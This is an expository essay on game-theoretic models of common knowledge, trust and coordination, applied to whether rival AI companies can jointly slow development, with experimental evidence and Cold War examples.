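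Even an announcement to the whole group can fail to create common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some listeners may miss it, or may think that others missed or misunderstood it. The speaker's honesty matters too. If listeners believe an announcement without knowing that it is true, they have only common belief, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge*.

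Private talks can sometimes replace a public event if everyone knows who talks to whom. Michael Chwe showed this with a model, described in the Encyclopedia, of people deciding whether to join a revolt. The model also fits four companies deciding whether to hold back. Each is willing to hold back if at least three of the four do, including itself, and each learns the intentions of every company it talks to.

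Suppose the companies sit at the corners of a square and each talks only to its two neighbours. Every company then knows of three willing companies, counting itself, and three are enough. But company 1 knows nothing about company 3, in the opposite corner. If company 3 were determined to race, company 2 would know this and would need company 4 to hold back, but it has never talked to company 4. So company 1 cannot count on company 2, and since every other company is in the same position, all four race.

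If companies 1, 2 and 3 instead all talk to one another, and company 4 talks only to company 3, there are still four conversations. But companies 1, 2 and 3 now have common knowledge that all three are willing to hold back, so they can do it together. Separate calls between chief executives could therefore leave the companies racing, when the same number of calls within a smaller group would have let some of them stop.

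### The coordinated attack

Chwe's companies can rely on their conversations, but the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978, drops the assumption that communication is reliable. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

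General A sends a messenger to tell General B to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether it arrived, so A has to send a confirmation back. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose a plan worked with k + 1 delivered messages. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but with no messages B has never heard of the attack. So the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

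They also prove that whenever generals following a correct plan attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. But if any message may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without any messages.

Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the time of arrival is uncertain. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or exactly one day later, and that both sides have common knowledge of this. The sender has to wait a day to be sure that the receiver has the message. Because the receiver can't tell when the message was sent, the receiver has to wait a day after getting it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. The sender therefore has to wait a second day to be sure that the receiver knows this. Each further level takes another day, so the two sides never reach common knowledge. If they share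 a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, they have common knowledge of the message after one day.

Even the muddy children don't meet this standard, because they don't all take in their father's words at precisely the same instant. Halpern and Moses accept this, and argue that only perfectly simultaneous action needs common knowledge in the strict sense. Weaker states of knowledge, they argue, are enough for many other kinds of coordination. For example, the generals could make a workable plan if they only needed a high probability that the second attacks when the first does.

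### The electronic mail game

The generals demand certainty, whereas a company in an assurance game needs only a probability of restraint above its trust threshold. But dropping the demand for certainty doesn't always solve the problem. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) constructs a case in which players who merely want the best average result also fail to coordinate on the better outcome.

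In his game, applied to our two companies, A runs a test on the dangers of the next generation of AI. If the test shows slight danger, both companies have reason for only weak concern, and x is 5 for both. If it shows serious danger, concern is moderate, and x is 3 for both. The two results are equally likely, and only A sees the result. When the danger is serious, A's computer automatically sends B an alert, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.01 chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. When the danger is slight, A's computer sends nothing. Each company then sees how many messages it has received and chooses between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice.

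If the companies had common knowledge that the danger was serious, they would be in the assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/2, and both could hold back and get 4 each. If they instead rely on messages that can get lost, two rational companies race every time.

| What the company has seen | What it cannot rule out | Highest possible belief in the other's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A: slight danger | Nothing relevant | Irrelevant, since racing is always better at x = 5 |
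| B: no alert | Slight danger, or a lost alert | About 0.01 |
| A: serious danger, no reply | Its alert was lost, or B's reply was | 0.4975 |
| B: an alert, but no answer to its reply | Its reply was lost, or A's answer was | 0.4975 |
| Either: any larger number of messages | Its last message was lost, or the answer was | 0.4975 |

If A has found serious danger and received no reply, either its alert was lost or the alert arrived and B's reply was lost. The prior probabilities of these events are 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Given that one of them happened, the probability that the alert was lost is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 0.5025. Vanderschraaf (2002), in *Notes*, derives this step from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For a loss rate of ε, the probability is 1/(2 − ε), which is above 1/2 however reliable the connection is.

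If A's alert was lost, B has heard nothing and races, as the second row of the table shows. So even if B would hold back after receiving an alert, A can assign a probability of at most 0.4975 to B's restraint, just under the threshold. Even at that probability, restraint would bring A an average of 1.990 and racing 1.995, so A races. B faces the same odds when it has received the alert but no answer to its reply. Either A never got the reply and races for the reason just given, or A got it and its answer was lost. So B races as well. The same argument then applies to A with one reply, to B with two messages, and so on without end.

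On average, 99 messages arrive before one fails. By then both companies know that the danger is serious, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still choose as if no message had arrived, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Rubinstein noted that we would not expect people to behave this way.

The induction starts from the claim that B races when it has heard nothing. Whether B does so depends on s, the prior probability that the companies give to slight danger before the test. When B receives no alert, either the danger is slight, with probability s, or it is serious and the alert was lost, with probability 0.01 × (1 − s). B is certain to race if s is the larger of the two, which requires s to be above about 0.0099. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses 0.51 for the state in which nobody sends a message, but here a prior of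 1 percent for slight danger is enough. Below that threshold, B would think the alert had probably been lost, and might hold back.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the failure in the example of two companies exchanging automatic e-mails persists when messages are timed more realistically. It also persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, as AI companies do when they meet in changing groups.

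The result is more sensitive to the payoffs. In the Encyclopedia's version, two friends want to meet at a restaurant, and going to the riskier branch is worthwhile only if the other has at least a 2/3 chance of coming. The companies' threshold of 1/2 is barely above the 0.4975 they can reach. If x were 2.9, the threshold would be about 0.476, and the induction would fail at its third step. A could then hold back whenever it found serious danger, and B whenever it received an alert.

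## Whether common knowledge is really required

If the two companies in the electronic mail game were slightly more concerned about the danger, they could hold back even without common knowledge. The strong reading of the fourth premise, that cooperation cannot begin without common knowledge, is therefore false for some games of this kind. The remaining question is how much less than common knowledge is enough for cooperation.

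### Enough confidence at every level

Suppose serious danger now produces strong concern, so x is 1 and the trust threshold is 1/4. Everything else stays the same, including the 0.01 chance that any message gets lost. Under a simple plan, A holds back whenever its test finds serious danger, and B holds back whenever it receives an alert. Here is what each company can expect if the other follows the plan.

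| What the company has seen | Chance that the other holds back | Average from restraint | Average from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slight danger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: no alert | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 1 |
| A: serious danger, no reply | 0.4975 | 1.99 | 1 |
| A: serious danger, and a reply | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B: an alert | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The plan is an equilibrium because neither company gains by departing from it, and it needs only one message to arrive. Even if one message in four got lost, A would see a 0.43 chance that B had received the alert. But it is also an equilibrium for both companies to race regardless of what they hear, so stronger concern makes restraint possible but not certain.

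Common p-belief explains why one message is enough in this game when 99 were too few in the other. Monderer and Samet developed the theory in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p.

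In the e-mail game, whenever the first alert arrives, B is certain that it arrived and A gives its arrival a probability of at least 0.4975. Both companies then know that the danger is serious, so the danger is common 0.4975-belief after one message. Later messages don't raise this figure, because whoever sent the last message to arrive is as unsure that it arrived as A was about the first. After 99 messages, the companies have dozens of levels of knowledge but still only common 0.4975-belief, which meets a trust threshold of 1/4 but not 1/2.

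A public announcement can help the companies cooperate more than a hundred confirmed messages would, even if either company might miss it. Suppose a research institute announces serious danger, and each company independently has a 99 percent chance of hearing it. A company that hears it is 99 percent sure that the other did too, so the danger is common 0.99-belief whenever both have heard. The companies could then hold back together even at x = 3.9, where the threshold is 0.91.

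These calculations assume that both companies know the loss rate, that both know x is 1 for the other as well, and that each expects the other to act on its payoffs. Lederman (2017) makes the same criticism of the theory in general in *Uncommon Knowledge*. The theory's results allow people to be unsure of one fact, but assume that they have common certainty about payoffs, prior probabilities and one another's rationality. This matters a great deal for AI companies, because a rival's x is what they are unsure of.

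### When each company has its own estimate

So far, A's test has shown exactly how serious the danger is, but real companies would each have their own rough estimate. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such situations in 1993, calling them global games, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used these games to explain currency crises.

To build one for the two companies, let d be the amount that danger takes off the payoff from racing.

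| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 − d |
| A races | 5 − d, 0 | 2 − d, 2 − d |

A does at least as well by holding back as by racing when 4q ≥ (5 − d)q + (2 − d)(1 − q), where q is again the chance that B holds back. This simplifies to q ≥ 2 − d. Whatever B does, racing is better for A if d is below 1, and holding back is better if d is above 2. If d is between 1 and 2, the companies are in an assurance game, and if d is common knowledge they may end up in either equilibrium, with both holding back or both racing.

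Now suppose that each company measures d with a small error of its own, and that all values of d were equally likely beforehand. If A's estimate is just above 1, A will hold back only if it is nearly certain that B will too. But B's estimate is about as likely to be lower than A's as higher, and if it is below 1, B races. So A races as well. That gives a company with a slightly higher estimate a reason to race, and repeating the argument shows that companies race at every estimate up to 1.5, where an even chance of restraint is enough. If A's estimate is instead just under 2, A needs hardly any confidence that B will hold back, and it sees at least an even chance that B's estimate is higher and that B will hold back. So A holds back, and by the same repetition companies hold back at every estimate down to 1.5.

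| d | Trust threshold | If d is common knowledge | If each company has its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None, racing is always better | Both race | Both race |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | Either equilibrium | Both race |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | Either equilibrium | Both hold back |
| 2.2 | No trust needed | Both hold back | Both hold back |

However small the errors are, as long as they exist, each company ends up making the choice that is better against a rival who is equally likely to race or hold back, which game theorists call the risk-dominant choice.

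In this model, common knowledge of the danger widens the range of possible outcomes, which can help or hurt, as the second and third rows show. At d = 1.3, companies relying on private estimates race, and common knowledge makes restraint possible. At d = 1.7, the companies hold back without common knowledge, and adding it would make it possible again for both to race because each expects the other to.

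The case for needing common knowledge is stronger when there are more companies. Suppose there are six, and a single company racing is enough to spoil the restraint of the rest. A company at the switching point then sees only a 1/6 chance that all five others have higher estimates than its own, so the companies hold back only if d is above about 1.83. This widens the range of danger in which private estimates produce a race and common knowledge might prevent it.

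Morris and Shin also found that people give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a company cares equally about matching its pace to the danger and matching it to its rival's pace, and that a public report is exactly as accurate as the company's own tests. If the company cared only about the danger, it would give the two equal weight. But the report also helps it predict what its rival will do, since the rival has read it. In equilibrium, the company gives the report a weight of 2/3 and its own tests 1/3. This extra weight makes a mistaken public report more harmful, and a falsely reassuring one could lead every company to speed up at once.

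### Lederman's objection

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the coordinated attack and the e-mail game don't show that coordination requires common knowledge. He imagines a general who sent seventeen messages in one night, didn't attack, and has to tell the Queen that seventeen weren't enough. A sensible general who has received four messages would reason that his colleague has received three, that anyone would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too. He can reason this way while knowing that they lack common knowledge.

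Lederman argues that the mathematical proof that the generals won't attack assumes they have common knowledge of each other's rationality, which real people don't have. Each general may suspect that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless, or that the other suspects this of him. Such a suspicion at any level is enough to block the proof.

In the companies' e-mail game, even a small suspicion that A is unusually conscientious can be enough for both companies to hold back. Suppose concern is moderate again, with a threshold of 1/2, and B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A holds back whenever it finds serious danger, even at a slight loss to itself. Suppose also that an ordinary A holds back once it has received a reply. If B receives an alert but no further answer, it puts the chance of A's restraint at 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4975, or about 0.5025. That is above the threshold, so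 B can hold back, and an ordinary A that receives B's reply can then safely do the same. Any suspicion of at least half a percent would be enough.

The figure is so small only because the companies were already close to the threshold for cooperating. In Lederman's version, the payoff is 1 for success and -2 for a failed attempt, which puts the threshold at 2/3, and one message in ten gets lost. The player who starts the cooperation thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other will go ahead regardless, and about 0.37 would be enough. Companies that would lose a lot by holding back alone would need to think it fairly likely that their rivals would hold back regardless.

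Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that people probably never have common knowledge of anything. In its example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, see a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press their buttons and the mast is taller than 100 cm, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone loses $100. Roman can't rule out that the mast looks slightly shorter to Columba than it does to him. If it did, she couldn't rule out that it looks shorter still to Roman, and so on. With Lederman's numbers, 37 such steps bring the apparent height below 100 cm, so the two lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that, even though both can plainly see that it is. Thomason, a philosopher who replies to Lederman, treats this as a refined form of an old sceptical worry that needs a philosophical answer rather than a technical repair. That may be right, but Roman and Columba should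 obviously press their buttons, and a theory that requires common knowledge for this has to explain how they can.

Lederman explains how people coordinate by appealing to their experience. They have often been in situations where one pattern of action was plainly best for everyone, and the others usually did their part. For example, pedestrians avoid walking into each other, and people passing soup don't let go until their neighbour has hold of it. Even in Lewis's theory of convention, as Lederman reads it, people follow a convention because others have followed it, and higher-order expectations aren't needed to explain what they do.

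This account is persuasive in the soup example, but it is less useful for AI companies. They have almost never stopped together, so they have little basis for predicting whether the others would stop, and they know one another mostly as competitors. If cooperation usually rests on precedent, the first joint slowdown is the hardest case, and it may require a public agreement in place of habit.

### Limited reasoning

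People may also coordinate because they reason only a limited number of steps about what others believe. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, shows that when players reason this way, their beliefs at very high levels do not affect the models' predictions. His framework covers level-k models, in which a level-0 player follows some simple rule and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below.

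In the e-mail game with moderate concern, we assume that a level-0 company holds back whenever it knows the danger is serious. At level 1, company A expects B to hold back after an alert, so A holds back once a reply shows that the alert arrived. At level 3, A needs two replies. Every two further steps of reasoning add one message that a company must receive before it holds back. After 99 messages, only a company that reasoned roughly a hundred steps ahead would still race.

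This argument depends on the level-0 rule. If the unreflective company races whatever it hears, the best reply at every higher level is also to race, and messages never help. When friends are choosing a restaurant, it is natural to assume that somebody will simply go to the better one. But the theory does not settle whether an AI company that learns of serious danger would hold back without reflection, because that depends on corporate habits.

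### Moving in turn

In all these games, the companies choose at the same moment. Halpern and Moses proved that common knowledge is necessary for actions that have to be simultaneous, but AI companies can act one after the other. If A starts a pause publicly, B can see it before deciding what to do. With moderate concern, B gets 4 by joining A and 3 by overtaking it, so B joins without needing to know what A believes.

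A's position improves too. Let f be the chance that B would rather join A's pause than overtake A. If A pauses first, it gets 4f on average. If A races, B sees this and races as well, so A gets 1. A should therefore pause first if f is at least 1/4. When both choose at once, the same payoffs require a probability of at least 1/2 that B will pause. The threshold is lower when A moves first because A can no longer gain by racing while B pauses.

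A needs even less confidence that B will follow if they can cooperate in small steps. Suppose the period is split into ten equal stages, A chooses first in each, and A can give up after one stage if B doesn't follow. A failed attempt then lowers A's average payoff from 1 to 0.9, while success raises it to 4, so A should try if f, the probability that B follows, is above about 0.03.

The most serious difficulty for the strong reading, on which cooperation requires common knowledge, is the case where one party acts first and the other follows. The first mover needs only a modest belief about the other's preferences, and the second needs only to see what the first did. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and OpenAI's decision to follow it had this form. This isn't a clean counterexample, though, because both companies had just publicly announced their concern, which may have made it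 common knowledge.

The requirement that companies can observe each other's actions is also demanding. Company B can see that company A has delayed a release, but it can't easily see that A has stopped a training run. If they cooperate in stages, a rival with weak concern about safety could follow A for nine stages and race in the tenth, when A has come to rely on it. With six companies, the first to act needs all five others to follow, or at least enough of them to make a difference. A binding promise to stop once the others do would remove some of this risk for A, but A would still need to be able to see whether they had stopped.

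### What people do in experiments

If cooperation depended on common knowledge, people who lacked it should hardly ever try to cooperate. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested how much common knowledge matters in four experiments, which had 1,033 participants in total according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which participants imagined that they were bakers. They could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that they would earn only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price was high enough. Participants learned the price either from a messenger, who told them varying amounts about what the butcher knew, or from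 a public loudspeaker.

Peters and colleagues ran a replication in 2019. FORRT's online atlas of replications records it as successful in the entry *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. The figures below are the shares of participants who chose to cooperate.

| What the participant knows | Study described by APS | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The good news only | About 10% | 39% |
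| That the partner knows it too | Just under half | 43% |
| That the partner also knows the participant knows | Just under half | 55% |
| Everything, from a public announcement | About 90% | 70% |

The knowledge conditions rank in the same order by cooperation rate in both studies, which supports the weak reading, that common knowledge makes cooperation more likely. The cooperation rate was about 80 percentage points higher with common knowledge than with private knowledge in the first study, but only 31 points higher in the replication, whose organizers excluded 345 people and kept 247. People did not wait for common knowledge in either study. Over half of the replication's participants chose to cooperate after a few levels of knowing what others knew, and three in ten declined even after a public announcement.

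Lederman doubts that such experiments test common knowledge. A loudspeaker is public in the everyday sense, and people may have learned that others respond to loudspeakers without thinking about what others know that they know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, looked for evidence of such thinking. They showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill in a library, and asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that he knows". When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 percent said yes. When each watched from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5 percent said yes.

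People thus infer endless levels of knowledge from public events, roughly as Lewis supposed. But the study recorded what people thought the guards believed, and nobody in it had to cooperate. It also found that people persistently saw more shared understanding than there was. Two of the three researchers made this error themselves when they designed the study, and the third caught it.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments, with 802 participants, on coordinating without common knowledge. Participants played two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart and can meet in the canteen only if both are early enough. However early they arrive, they never have common knowledge that both are early enough. Participants tried to meet anyway, even when they had very few levels of shared knowledge and a failed attempt carried a heavy penalty.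 So a lack of common knowledge doesn't reliably stop people from trying to cooperate, and some try when they shouldn't.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared public and private information in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). In groups of 15, participants chose between a safe payment and a larger one that they would receive only if enough of the others chose it too. In some groups, everyone saw the true size of the larger payment, while in others each participant saw a private estimate of it. In both conditions, nearly everyone took the risk once the larger payment was above some level, as the theory of global games predicts. That level was modestly lower with public information, so people cooperated somewhat more often. Public information also did not make behaviour erratic, even though the game then has two equilibria.

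None of these participants had much to lose. A baker who guesses wrong loses only an imaginary profit, while a company that halts alone may lose its lead, its investors and its best staff. That raises the trust threshold, so the confidence that was enough in the experiments may not be enough for a company. Companies and governments also have analysts who can work through the third and fourth levels of a rival's beliefs, and they have weeks to do it, which might make them more hesitant than a student with a minute to choose. But they can also ask questions, watch what others do and move in small steps, which the experiments did not allow. The finding that public news helps is more likely to apply to companies and governments than any of the percentages.

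The experimenters also told everyone what the other players stood to gain. The baker may not know whether the butcher has heard the price, but has no reason to doubt that the butcher wants to make money. An AI company that hears a rival's public warning also has to judge whether the rival would really prefer a joint slowdown to a lead, a doubt that the loudspeaker announcements in these experiments did not have to resolve.

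## How small doubts about motives undo cooperation

Unlike the baker in those experiments, an AI company may misjudge what the others want and race as a result. A misperceived interest is a mistaken belief about what another actor wants, rather than what it can do. In the game between companies A and B, either company could misjudge the other's x, the payoff a company gets from racing while its rival holds back. For example, A might think B's x is 5 when it is really 3.

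Other mistakes can also lead A to race, and they need different corrections.

| What A is wrong about | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| B's interest | A thinks B would overtake a restrained rival, but B would join it | Evidence of what B prefers |
| B's capability | A thinks B is about to catch up, but B is a year behind | Evidence of B's progress |
| The danger | A thinks a disaster is much less likely than it is | Research on the danger |
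| B's view of A | A thinks B expects it to race, but B trusts it | Evidence of what B believes about A |

A full inventory of B's chips and training runs would correct A's mistakes about B's capability, but A would learn little from it about whether B would join a pause. Misreading a motive also does not always make the two sides miss an agreement. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, counts an opportunity as missed only if the parties preferred, or would have preferred, some available alternative to no agreement. If B would prefer both sides racing to both holding back, they did not miss an opportunity by failing to agree to hold back.

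### From a 5 percent doubt to a certain race

Suppose A and B each know their own x but not the other's. It is common knowledge how often each kind of company occurs, and each kind has its own trust threshold.

| Share of possible rivals | x | Trust threshold | Highest possible chance that the other holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 4 | None, always races | Irrelevant |
| 10% | 3.96 | 96% | 95% |
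| 15% | 3.89 | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 3.67 | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 3.18 | 55% | 50% |

Because 5 percent of companies race regardless, no company can be more than 95 percent sure that a rival will cooperate. Companies that need to be 96 percent sure therefore race too, which leaves at most 85 percent that might cooperate. Companies that need 90 percent can work this out, so they also race, which leaves 70 percent. Those that need 75 percent then race, which leaves only half of all possible companies. These need 55 percent, so they race as well.

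Both companies are therefore certain to race, even though 95 percent of possible companies prefer joint restraint. This holds even if A and B are both in the half most willing to hold back, so that each would gladly have done so alongside the other. Both are also right about how common committed racers are.

This result depends on the numbers chosen, however. If 4 percent raced regardless and 11 percent needed 96 percent confidence, the unravelling would not start, and all but the committed racers could hold back. The same is true if 5 percent raced regardless and everyone else needed 55 percent confidence. The small doubt undoes cooperation in the example only because there are companies at every level of willingness between the committed racers and the most willing, so each group that drops out lowers the next group's confidence enough that it drops out too.

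### The arms race model

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström built the general model behind this example in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building weapons corresponds to racing here, and each government has these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
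| Race | μ − c | −c |

Here d is the harm from being left behind, μ (mu) is the gain from getting ahead, and c is the cost of racing, which can be moral or political as well as financial. The two governments' costs are drawn independently from the same range, and each government knows everything in the model except the other's cost. All costs are below d, so racing is always the best reply to racing. A government whose cost is below μ races whatever the other does, but such governments are rare if μ is small.

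Whether fear spreads depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which requires that, for every cost c, the share of governments with a cost of c or less is at least c/d. If a government with cost c expects every government with a lower cost to race, then holding back gives it at least a c/d chance of losing d, so its expected loss is at least c. Racing costs it c but also gives it some chance of gaining μ, so it races. The same reasoning applies at every cost, so racing is the only equilibrium, however small μ is.

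For example, let d be 10, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 8, and let μ be 0.4. Then 5 percent of governments race regardless. Fear of them raises the share that races to 11 percent, fear of those 11 percent raises it to 18, and the following steps bring it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. If only one government in a thousand raced regardless, the share would still reach 100 percent, but in more steps.

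Governments that never race can stop the spread. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011), some governments have costs of racing so high (above d) that they hold back even if they expect the other side to race. If costs run up to 12.5 instead of 8, a fifth of governments hold back in this way. If 5 percent still race whatever they expect the other side to do, the spread stops when 20 percent are racing, three quarters of them out of fear.

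Fear doesn't always lead to more racing, though. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting aggression makes each side more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes each side more cautious. If A thought that a race between them would be worse for it than letting B get ahead, its doubts about B would be a reason to hold back.

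In a remark after their main proof, Baliga and Sjöström note that the fear cannot spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge. In the example with five kinds of company, suppose it is common knowledge that A needs only 55 percent confidence that B will hold back to do the same. If every possible kind of B except the committed racers holds back, A has 95 percent confidence and can hold back too. Those kinds of B can hold back because they are sure that A will. This requires no further information about B.

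It would not be enough for B to learn in secret that A prefers joint restraint. A would still expect B to act on the original doubts and race, so A would race, and B would foresee that. This supports the fourth premise, that making concern common knowledge would let cooperation start. It also makes the task easier than the premise suggests, since it may be enough to make one company's motives common knowledge. But it must be common knowledge that A prefers joint restraint, not just that A is worried.

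### How talk can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium of this model in which cheap talk makes a race unlikely, even though every kind of government wants its rival to hold back and so has reason to say whatever achieves that. Before choosing, both governments announce at the same time whether they are hawks or doves.

| Kind of government | What it says | What it wants most |
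|---|---|---|
| Very tough: committed racers and those close to them | Dove | A rival that holds back while it races |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | To know what the rival will do, so that it can do the same |
| Normal: all the rest | Dove | A rival that holds back |

If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, since committed racers never say it. If only one says it, both race. If both say "dove", normal governments hold back and very tough ones race. A fairly tough government says "hawk" because, although this makes a race more likely, it can then be certain of matching its rival. That leaves only very tough and normal governments saying "dove". With no fairly tough governments between them, fear can't spread from the very tough to the normal if the very tough are rare enough.

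The results below come from solving their equations with d at 10 and costs between 0 and 8 as before. If the governments did not talk, both would race every time.

| Share that races regardless | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Talk comes close to preventing a race only if committed racers are very rare, and normal governments are sometimes harmed by trusting a rival. Talk may also fail completely, because there is another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear and race.

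The more serious problem for AI companies is that saying "dove" is informative only because some governments refuse to say it. If every company uses the same conciliatory words, those words don't show which companies would hold back. The companies' declarations of September 2026 may have had this weakness.

### Burglars and false alarms

The idea that each side's fear can increase the other's is much older than this model. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. In his story, reprinted in Schelling (1980), a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

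In Schelling's first model, fear does not compound. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and both know these chances. At 20 percent each, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking a rival who also chooses peace is worth only 0.4, so both choose peace and the only risk is the original one of error or irrationality. The same is true whenever both chances are below 50 percent, but if either is above 50 percent, both sides attack.

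Schelling found that fear compounds if it makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. A man's nervousness frightens the burglar he is facing, and the burglar's fear makes the man more nervous still. Military warning systems can have the same effect. A government that fears attack will respond to weaker evidence, so it is more likely to respond to a false alarm, which gives its rival more to fear.

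AI companies would face this problem if they had agreed to pause and relied on rumours about each other's training runs. A company that resumed training on weak evidence would rarely be caught off guard by a rival's cheating, but it would often end the pause by mistake. Statements about motives would not help much. Baliga and Sjöström likewise argue that in Schelling's problem, cheap talk can help when the doubt is about preferences, but not when it comes from a faulty warning system.

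### Why rivals look worse than they are

An actor can mistake a cautious rival for a committed racer. The political scientist Robert Jervis traced part of the reason to the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to keep shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. An AI company that trains a powerful model to study its dangers creates a similar problem, because its rivals see another powerful model.

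Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when leaders don't understand it. Such leaders assume others know their intentions are peaceful, so they treat any objection as a sign of hostile intent. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said it was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Acheson agreed. On that reasoning, any Soviet protest would prove that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

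Officials can even overlook joint restraint as an option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, and recommended building, but left out the case in which neither did. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders also tend to see a rival's conduct as more centrally planned than it is. An AI company could likewise mistake a rival's rushed release for a strategy when it resulted from a quarrel between two departments.

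These are mistakes, but a cautious actor can also have good reasons for distrust. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models rational distrust between states that are either security seekers, which prefer to return cooperation, or expansionists, which prefer to exploit it. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker. Cooperation is possible when each side's trust is high enough given its own payoffs. Because the model has only two kinds of state, fear cannot spread through a chain of intermediate cases, so a very small doubt does no harm.

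Kydd also models states that are unsure of each other's beliefs. Suppose company A has a trust threshold of 50 percent and is 80 percent sure that B prefers joint restraint. If A sees only a 60 percent chance that such a B would trust it enough to hold back, it puts the overall chance of B's restraint at 48 percent. That is below A's threshold, so A races even though it is fairly confident about B's motives.

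In Kydd's models, two states that seek only security can end up as enemies, but distrust is much more likely to arise when at least one side really is expansionist. Kydd reads the start of the Cold War this way, with a security-minded United States facing a Soviet Union that may well have been expansionist. His reading calls for some caution, because the models allow so many patterns of behaviour that they can fit almost any history. Even so, AI companies can't assume that a breakdown of trust was a misunderstanding.

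### Two false alarms and a true one

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the true number was about four.

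This was mainly a mistake about capability, which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged by boasting. But forecasting what a rival will build also requires guessing what it wants, and the high forecasts assumed that Moscow would build long-range missiles quickly once it could. Better photographs let analysts correct the count without having to determine what Khrushchev wanted.

In November 1983, the Soviet Union misread NATO's motives during Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Ronald Reagan had no plan to attack, and he was surprised by how much the Soviets feared that he did.

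How close the two sides came to war is still disputed. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war, but a 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers took the Soviet alarm much more seriously. Either way, American leaders' confidence in their own good intentions did not reassure Soviet leaders, who could not see those intentions.

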